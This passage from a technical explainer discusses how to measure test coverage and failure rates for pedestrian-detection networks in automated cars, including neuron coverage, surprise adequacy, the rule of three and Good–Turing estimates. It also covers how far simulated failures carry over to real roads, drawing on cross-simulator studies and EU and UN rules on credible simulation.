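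The convention protects only against gaps in the list of contexts. A wheelchair user on a bright city street belongs to the same context as people walking there, so the calculation applies the walkers' miss rate to that person and gives no warning, even if no test image contained a wheelchair.

### Coverage inside the network

Developers of ordinary safety-critical software often have to show that their tests have run every branch of the code. O'Brien and colleagues say such techniques are difficult or impossible to apply directly to neural networks, because a network's behaviour depends on its trained weights. Researchers have looked for a substitute measure based on the network's internal numbers, which would also mean that testers don't have to name the conditions.

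Neuron coverage is the closest imitation of branch coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image:

neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

DeepXplore, a 2017 tool that Borg and colleagues describe among earlier work, alters images until similar driving networks disagree, and also tries to raise neuron coverage. It found faults, but the search for disagreement could have found them without the coverage target.

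Later evidence is mostly against using neuron coverage to judge tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that tests with higher neuron coverage detected fewer faults and looked less natural. This isn't very surprising, because a picture of random noise may activate neurons that no street scene does, which raises coverage without testing pedestrian detection. Two neurons may also both count as covered even if no test has activated them together.

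Surprise adequacy compares a test image with the training data instead. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) introduced it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*. In the distance-based version, the program records the neuron outputs for an image *x* and finds the closest training example *a* of the class that the network has predicted. It then finds the training example *b* of any other class that is closest to *a*:

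surprise = distance from *x* to *a* / distance from *a* to *b*

The division scales the result to the gap between classes. To turn surprise into coverage, testers split its range into equal steps and calculate the share of steps with at least one test image. If the range runs from 0 to 2 in ten steps and the images fall into seven of them, surprise coverage is 70%. The figure also depends on the upper limit of the range, which the tester chooses.

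The toy detector from the second section shows how the formula works and where it can fail. Its only feature is the strength of leg-like edges, which is about 1 for the cones in its training images and 3 for the people:

| Test object | Feature | Predicted as | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pedestrian | 2.8 | Pedestrian | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 |
| Stack of fence posts | 6 | Pedestrian | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
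| Person in a wheelchair | 0.5 | Cone | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 |

The measure correctly marks the fence posts as strange, but it rates the wheelchair user, whom the detector misses, almost as familiar as an ordinary pedestrian, because none of the detector's features distinguish a seated person from a cone. A real network has thousands of features, so the problem is less extreme, but any measure built on a detector's own features will miss differences that those features don't capture.

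The evidence linking surprise to errors is stronger than the evidence linking neuron coverage to errors. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that networks made more mistakes on more surprising images. In a 2020 case study with a network that outlines objects in road scenes, Kim and other colleagues used this link to predict performance on unlabelled images, cutting labelling costs by up to half. However, in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared ways of picking the test images most likely to expose an error. Simple measures of the network's own confidence did better than neuron coverage or surprise and required much less computation.

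Most of this research concerns networks that give one label to a whole image. A pedestrian detector may return ten boxes or none, so testers have to decide whether to measure the image or each box. If they measure only the boxes, a missed person has no surprise value. The distance-based formula also needs at least two classes, but SMIRK's detector has only one, "pedestrian".

Plain distances between features do not require a second class. Recent monitor tests on object detectors, by Chen and Wang and by Zimmermann and colleagues, moderately support using these distances as a sign of likely errors. Neither study shows that a test set with a wide spread of distances finds more kinds of failure, which would have to be true for the spread to measure coverage. Unfamiliar images are also not always difficult, as SMIRK's construction worker showed.

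Coverage measures can help testers choose which images to test. An image far from everything already tested is worth running, regardless of the coverage figure. But a target such as "95% neuron coverage" has no established meaning for pedestrian safety.

### What nobody put on the list

Hodge and colleagues note that the operational design domain of a car meant to drive anywhere is the whole real world. No list of conditions will be complete for such a car, and even SMIRK's short list leaves out most of what a country road can contain. Two statistical rules allow limited conclusions about what is missing if the tests are a random sample.

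The first is the rule of three. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent random trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

After 25 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/25, or about 12%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A simulator can run that many, but repeating one scenario 3,000 times would count as little more than one trial.

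The rule covers unlisted conditions as long as the sampling can produce them. Random drives on real roads will occasionally include a person in a costume, even if no one thought to list costumes. A simulator can produce only what its developers built into it, so 3,000 random runs without a failure support a claim only about conditions in the simulator.

The other rule estimates how much remains unseen. Suppose a car makes 1,000 random drives, and someone notes the most unusual event in each. Many kinds of event recur, but 20 kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next drive brings a new kind is

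kinds seen exactly once / number of drives = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

This is because only 20 of the 1,000 drives had an event that occurred in no other drive, so a drive picked at random has a 20 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. The chance that the next drive brings a new event should be about the same. Because this estimate rests on only 20 events, the true figure could be anywhere between roughly 1% and 3%.

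The result also depends on how finely events are divided into kinds. If "wheelchair" and "wheelchair with an umbrella" are separate kinds, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. The count includes only events that are noticed, so if the car's own detector records them, the count will omit anyone it misses. The 2% doesn't measure danger, because the next new event could be a child in a dinosaur costume in the car's path or a sofa on the pavement.

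Neither rule applies to hand-picked scenarios. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its pedestrian scenarios, but this does not show that its failure rate is at most 12%, because the developers chose the scenarios to fill classes. Other scenarios could have produced failures. The error is easier to see with the Good–Turing estimate. If testers deliberately make all 25 scenarios different and count each as its own kind, every kind occurs once, and the estimate is 25/25, or 100%.

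Search algorithms distort the numbers in the other direction. Suppose a search finds one collision behind a parked van and then generates 100 close variants of it. No kind of failure occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 0%, even though the search may never have tried fog. The rule of three also fails, because a search that gets stuck among harmless scenes can run 3,000 simulations without a collision and never test the dangerous ones.

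Testers can use hand-picked and searched scenarios to find faults, and a separate random sample, drawn before anyone has seen the results, to estimate failure rates. If developers fix a new hazard found by a search, testers need a fresh random sample because the old one measured the previous version of the system.

| Measure | What it counts | What it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
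| Coverage of single conditions | Listed classes that appear in at least one test | A list such as an ODD description, with quantities cut into classes | Failures that need a combination, or conditions missing from the list |
| Pair-wise or *t*-way coverage | Combinations of two, or *t*, values | The same list, and a record of impossible combinations | Failures that need more than *t* conditions, or differences within a class |
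| Coverage weighted by frequency | The share of encounters that fall into tested classes | Real-world frequencies | The importance of rare but dangerous conditions |
| Network Generalization Prediction | The expected miss rate in a new place | Labelled test results and the new mix of contexts | Miss rates in untested contexts, or for people the contexts don't distinguish |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons that at least one test has activated | Access to the network and a threshold | Whether the tests are relevant or would find faults |
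| Surprise coverage and feature distances | How widely the tests spread around the training data | The network's outputs for training and test images | Unfamiliar people whose features look ordinary to the detector |
| Rule of three | The highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Independent random trials | Anything about hand-picked or searched tests, or about places not sampled |
| Good–Turing estimate | The chance that the next event is of a new kind | Random drives and a fixed definition of "kind" | What the new event will be, or how dangerous |

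## Whether simulated failures carry over to real roads

Even a test plan that covers fog thoroughly may cover only simulated fog. Rendered images are themselves unfamiliar to a detector trained on photographs, so when it misses a pedestrian in simulated fog, the cause may be the fog, the rendering or both. Rendering is a confounding factor because the test does not separate its effect from that of the fog.

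The effect can appear without bad weather. In *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), a lidar detector trained on real recordings had trouble finding vehicles in one type of simulated lidar data from CARLA, especially the vehicles that were harder to detect.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the simulation-to-reality gap can mislead testers. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, so engineers may spend weeks on a fault in the simulator. False confidence occurs when the system does well in the simulated test but fails in reality.

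### Separating the fog from the rendering

Suppose a detector trained on photographs has these miss rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 5% | Unknown |
| Simulated images | 12% | 30% |

Comparing the 30% with the 5% would blame the fog for 25 percentage points. But the detector already misses 7 points more people in clear simulated images than in clear real ones, and fog adds only 18 points within the simulator. There are at least two ways to use this result to predict the miss rate in real fog:

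- adding the simulated increase: 5% + (30% − 12%) = 23%
- multiplying by the simulated ratio: 5% × (30% / 12%) = 12.5%

The first calculation assumes that fog adds the same number of misses on real roads as in simulation, and the second assumes that it multiplies them by the same factor. One gives 230 misses per 1,000 pedestrians and the other 125, and the simulated results don't show which assumption is right.

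The real rate could also lie outside this range. Thick fog might hide the artificial textures that confuse the detector in clear simulated images. Rendering would then add no misses in fog, and the real rate could be close to 30%. Or the simulator's fog might be much thicker than the real fog it represents, and the real rate could be barely above 5%.

A fairly small set of real images could help to decide between the two calculations. For 200 pedestrians in separate foggy scenes, they predict 46 and 25 misses. Chance would usually shift these counts by no more than about 12 and 9, respectively, so the result would tend to favour one calculation.

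Real scenes that match simulated ones are hard to find. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) states that a proper comparison needs real images with the same configuration as the simulated ones, labelled with each object's position, orientation, colour and type. No such dataset existed for its scenes, so the researchers compared only the effect of hiding part of a car.

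Another solution is to train the detector on simulated images, as SMIRK's developers did. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila trained a segmentation network on 7,394 CARLA images and tested it in CARLA. They found that a pedestrian figure's share of the training images did not directly predict how well the network recognised it. The difference between rendered and real images can't explain this result, because the network was trained and tested on rendered images. But the result comes from a network that no car on a real road would use.

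### The same pedestrian tests in two simulators

A failure that depends on how one simulator draws or moves a pedestrian may disappear in another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested this with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC (which also runs SMIRK).

The test scene was deliberately simple, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It ran 40 times in each simulator, for a total of 400 tests per simulator. A test counted as a failure if PeVi did not detect the pedestrian and the car hit them or came very close.

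The totals were almost the same, with 229 failures in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each simulator's tests in the other one:

| Failures found in | Rerun in | Missed again | Detected this time | No longer a close encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan (229) | Pro-SiVIC | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC (236) | PreScan | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only 34% of PreScan's failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of Pro-SiVIC's recurred in PreScan. Most of the PreScan failures that didn't recur disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so those cases are weak evidence about detection. Among the 123 that remained close encounters, PeVi missed the pedestrian again in 63%. It also missed the pedestrian in 38 tests that it had passed in PreScan.

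The best predictor of failure also differed between the simulators. In PreScan it was a car speed above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's direction combined with a walking speed of at least 1.17 m/s. A developer with only one simulator would have investigated only one of these possible explanations. The only pattern that held in both was that PeVi failed every test at 72 km/h or more.

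PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who pumped her arms like a sprinter. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the sensor models or the simulators' movement calculations. It used software from 2018 and 2019, so the percentages may not apply to current versions.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and prioritizing results that hold in all of them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane keeping, where two simulators together predicted a model's failures better than either one alone. However, those failures occurred in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system, not on a road. Two simulators can also produce the same wrong result if they share a flaw, such as failing to reproduce the glare of reflective strips.

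### The same factors in real and synthetic images

In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) checked which properties of the image or the pedestrian made detection worse in simulated images and in real ones. He trained six types of detector on KI-A, a large set of computer-generated street scenes, and then fine-tuned five of them on CityPersons, a set of real photographs from German cities.

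He could measure 14 properties in both the synthetic and the real images, and he reached the same conclusion about 11 of them. For example, heavy occlusion and a faint outline harmed detection in both sets, while overall brightness had no clear effect in either. Crowding and the pedestrian's brightness affected detection only in the synthetic images, and the number of visible pixels only in the real ones.

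Smajić classed ten of the 14 properties as harmful in the synthetic images and nine in the real ones. The two sets of classifications agree on 11 properties, but they would agree on about eight by chance if they were unrelated.

Some of the results that agree overall also differ in detail. Distance counts as harmful in both sets, but detectors did best on people close to the camera in the real images and worse on them in the synthetic ones. These are the people a car has least time to avoid. The real photographs had no occlusion measurements, so Smajić estimated occlusion with a formula fitted to the synthetic data.

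Thick fog reduced detection in the synthetic images by more than half. CityPersons has no fog labels, so Smajić could not compare this drop with one in real photographs. Because he trained the detectors on the same kind of image he tested them on, his results also don't show how a detector trained only on photographs would behave in a simulator.

### A vendor's claim of a 10% gap

In *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025), Parallel Domain, a company that sells simulation software, ran the same three general-purpose detectors on real and simulated images and reported a gap of at most 10% between the results. The real images were 245 frames from 26 residential scenes recorded by Waymo, and the simulated images came from eight virtual locations.

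The 10% is an average of the differences in three accuracy scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1. That average was 0.10 for a detector called Dino, 0.07 for GLIP and about 0.02 for YOLO v8. The company's summary understates the difference in one of the three scores, mean average precision. It gives a range of 1% to 3%, but the company's own figure for Dino is 0.098.

Parallel Domain acknowledges that the real and simulated scenes do not match exactly. These differences could have increased or reduced the gap. Dino and GLIP also found people somewhat more easily in the simulator than in reality, and a difference in that direction leads to false confidence. Above all, the comparison was not designed to test wheelchairs, reflective strips or any other unfamiliar condition.

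Even identical average scores on real and simulated images would not show that a detector misses the same pedestrians in both. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in real images and 10 of the same 100 in matched simulated images, but only three are missed in both. The miss rates are equal, but the simulation predicts seven misses that do not occur in the real images and fails to predict seven that do.

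*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) therefore compares results object by object in paired real and synthetic images. It gives examples where a network detects a nearby car in one image of the pair but misses it in the other.

Independent evidence from whole images also suggests that averages hide much of the difference between real and synthetic results. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) compared photographs of obstacles on roads with versions of the same scenes containing generated objects. Detection results for the real and generated versions correlated only moderately, at 0.44 to 0.61 across four generated sets. The generated objects differed from the real ones, so rendering is not the only reason for the disagreement.

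A simulator can also hide false positives by leaving out the objects that cause them. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) used a digital twin of real streets to train roadside lidar detectors. On one set of real recordings, two thirds of the high-confidence pedestrian boxes were on street clutter that the twin did not contain, so tests in the twin alone could not have revealed these errors.

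### The right answer for the wrong reason

A detector can find the same person in both images of a pair but rely on different evidence in each. For example, it might recognise a simulated pedestrian by the unnaturally sharp edge the renderer draws around them. Real fog would blur that edge, so success in simulation would be misleading.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a network relies on the same parts of a real image and its synthetic counterpart. A program searches for a small change to an image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. A map of the pixels it has to change most shows which parts of the image the output depends on. The program makes a map for each of the two images and measures how much the maps differ.

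They applied this to three networks, one that steers, one that marks drivable road and one that marks lane lines. The networks did not reliably use similar evidence for synthetic images that looked more like the real ones or led to more similar outputs. The maps are approximate and depend on the search settings, and none of the three networks detects pedestrians. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a realistic image or a matching output as proof that a simulated test is valid.

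### Putting part of the test in the real world

Track tests can show whether both the detector's and the car's behaviour carry over from simulation. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests with an automated car and a pedestrian in simulation and on a track. The simulated and track runs could differ because GPS errors changed the starting position, the car or pedestrian moved differently, the simulated lidar returned fewer points, or the driving software ran on different hardware.

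To measure the remaining gap, the researchers recorded what happened on the track and simulated those conditions again, five times per test, which showed how much the results varied by chance. The simulated and real paths overlapped considerably but were not the same. In one case, the driving software failed to start from the real car's position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.

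*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) inserts virtual obstacles and jaywalkers into the camera images of a real car. The researchers placed a real object and its virtual copy at the same spot and compared the images, the output of the perception software and the braking. They report small differences in all three, though the car's path also differed slightly.

When testers insert a rendered pedestrian into a real driving scene, the road, the light and the car's brakes are all real, which removes most of the confounding. But the pedestrian is still artificial, and its appearance matters most when testing whether a detector recognises an unfamiliar person.

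### Whether more realistic images reveal different failures

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) combined a search for failures with a generative adversarial network (GAN) that makes simulated images look more like photographs. The AirSim simulator produces a map that assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, car or person. The GAN, trained on Cityscapes photographs, turns that map into a realistic street image. The search looks for simulated camera positions from which a segmentation network outlines cars badly, and it favours images unlike those it has already found.

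This search found more distinct failures than a similar search without the GAN, so the realism step changes the results. Retraining the segmentation network on the images raised its accuracy by 8 percentage points, which suggests the images were useful. Neither result shows how many of the failures would recur in real photographs of the same scenes.

The GAN can also cause false failures. If it generates no recognisable car where the map has one, the test counts this as the segmentation network's error. Attaoui and colleagues note that only humans can reliably check for this, so their program uses rules of thumb to discard doubtful images.

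Tests of unfamiliar pedestrians have a more basic problem. The map labels a pedestrian only as "person", so the GAN has no information about a reflective jacket and will generate clothes like those in its training photographs. Its images suit a detector trained on the same photographs because they look familiar, but the GAN may remove the unfamiliar feature along with the artificial look.

The diffusion methods described earlier keep more of the original picture, but the number of failures they produced depended heavily on the kind of editing. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports that a diffusion step raised detection scores for cars, buses and trucks in virtual copies of real scenes. A higher score is evidence of realism only if it is closer to the score on the real images, because a generator that made every vehicle unusually easy to detect would also raise the score.

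Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same lack of evidence across the field when they reviewed 235 studies. Although 94% reported some way of measuring the simulation-to-reality gap or validating a remedy, only 61 studies used measures from more than one category, such as the similarity of sensor data and the behaviour of the car. A study needs both to show whether more realistic images make test results more accurate.

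### Finding faults, ranking detectors and estimating failure rates

How realistic a simulator must be depends on how testers use its results. Finding possible faults to investigate requires the least realism. If a detector misses people in simulated fog, testers can first run the same scene in clear weather to see whether rendering alone causes the misses. They can then try a second simulator, and finally stage the situation on a track or look for similar real images. A false alarm wastes some time, but one miss on the track or in real images confirms that the fault exists. If the simulation finds no failures, however, this procedure gives no evidence that the detector is safe.

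A simulator can rank detectors reliably only if its rendering affects them about equally. Suppose detector A misses 5% of people in real images and 12% in simulated ones, while detector B misses 7% and 9%. B would rank higher in simulation, although A is better in real images. With Parallel Domain's simulator, the average gap between real and simulated results ranged from about 2 to 10 points depending on the detector, so a lead of a few points in that simulator could be due to rendering.

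To check whether a ranking of detectors in simulation holds on real roads, testers need results for several detectors on both real and simulated images of the same condition. Three detectors are too few, because two unrelated rankings of three have a one in six chance of matching. With five, the chance falls to one in 120.

Estimating a real failure rate is the most demanding use. It requires real and simulated results for the same conditions, a tested rule for converting simulated results into real ones, and real-world data on how often each condition occurs. The estimate's margin of error must also include the uncertainty in the conversion rule. In the invented fog example, running a million more simulations would make the 12% and 30% figures more precise but would not narrow the 12.5% to 23% range.

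Showing that a detector misses fewer than 5% of people requires a much more accurate simulator than looking for faults does. An error of ten percentage points may not matter when testers are looking for faults, but it makes the simulator useless for confirming such a low miss rate. Calibrating the simulator also requires real images, which are scarce for rare conditions, and testers often turned to simulation for that reason.

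### How regulators judge a simulation

Regulators accept simulated results as part of the evidence for an automated vehicle, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and the UN guidelines on validating automated driving use the same five criteria:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and what risks come with relying on it.
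- **Accuracy:** how closely it reproduces real measurements.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the system under test and its operational design domain.

The manufacturer documents the simulation's limits, compares its output with physical tests and estimates the remaining uncertainty. The approval authority reviews this evidence and can run its own tests. The rules set no single limit for the acceptable gap between simulation and physical tests, which is sensible because a simulation can be accurate enough for braking distances and still render pedestrians poorly. Without such a limit, however, much depends on which comparisons the manufacturer chooses and how closely the authority questions them.

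A UN working party completed a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026, with a vote planned for that June. Under the draft, manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. They can support it with simulation alongside track and road tests, but here too they must show that the simulation is credible.

Under these criteria, a comparison like Parallel Domain's could support using a simulator for ordinary pedestrians on residential streets, but it would not show that the simulator is fit for testing reflective strips at night. For that, the manufacturer would need measurements of how real strips reflect headlights into the camera and evidence that the simulated strips do the same.
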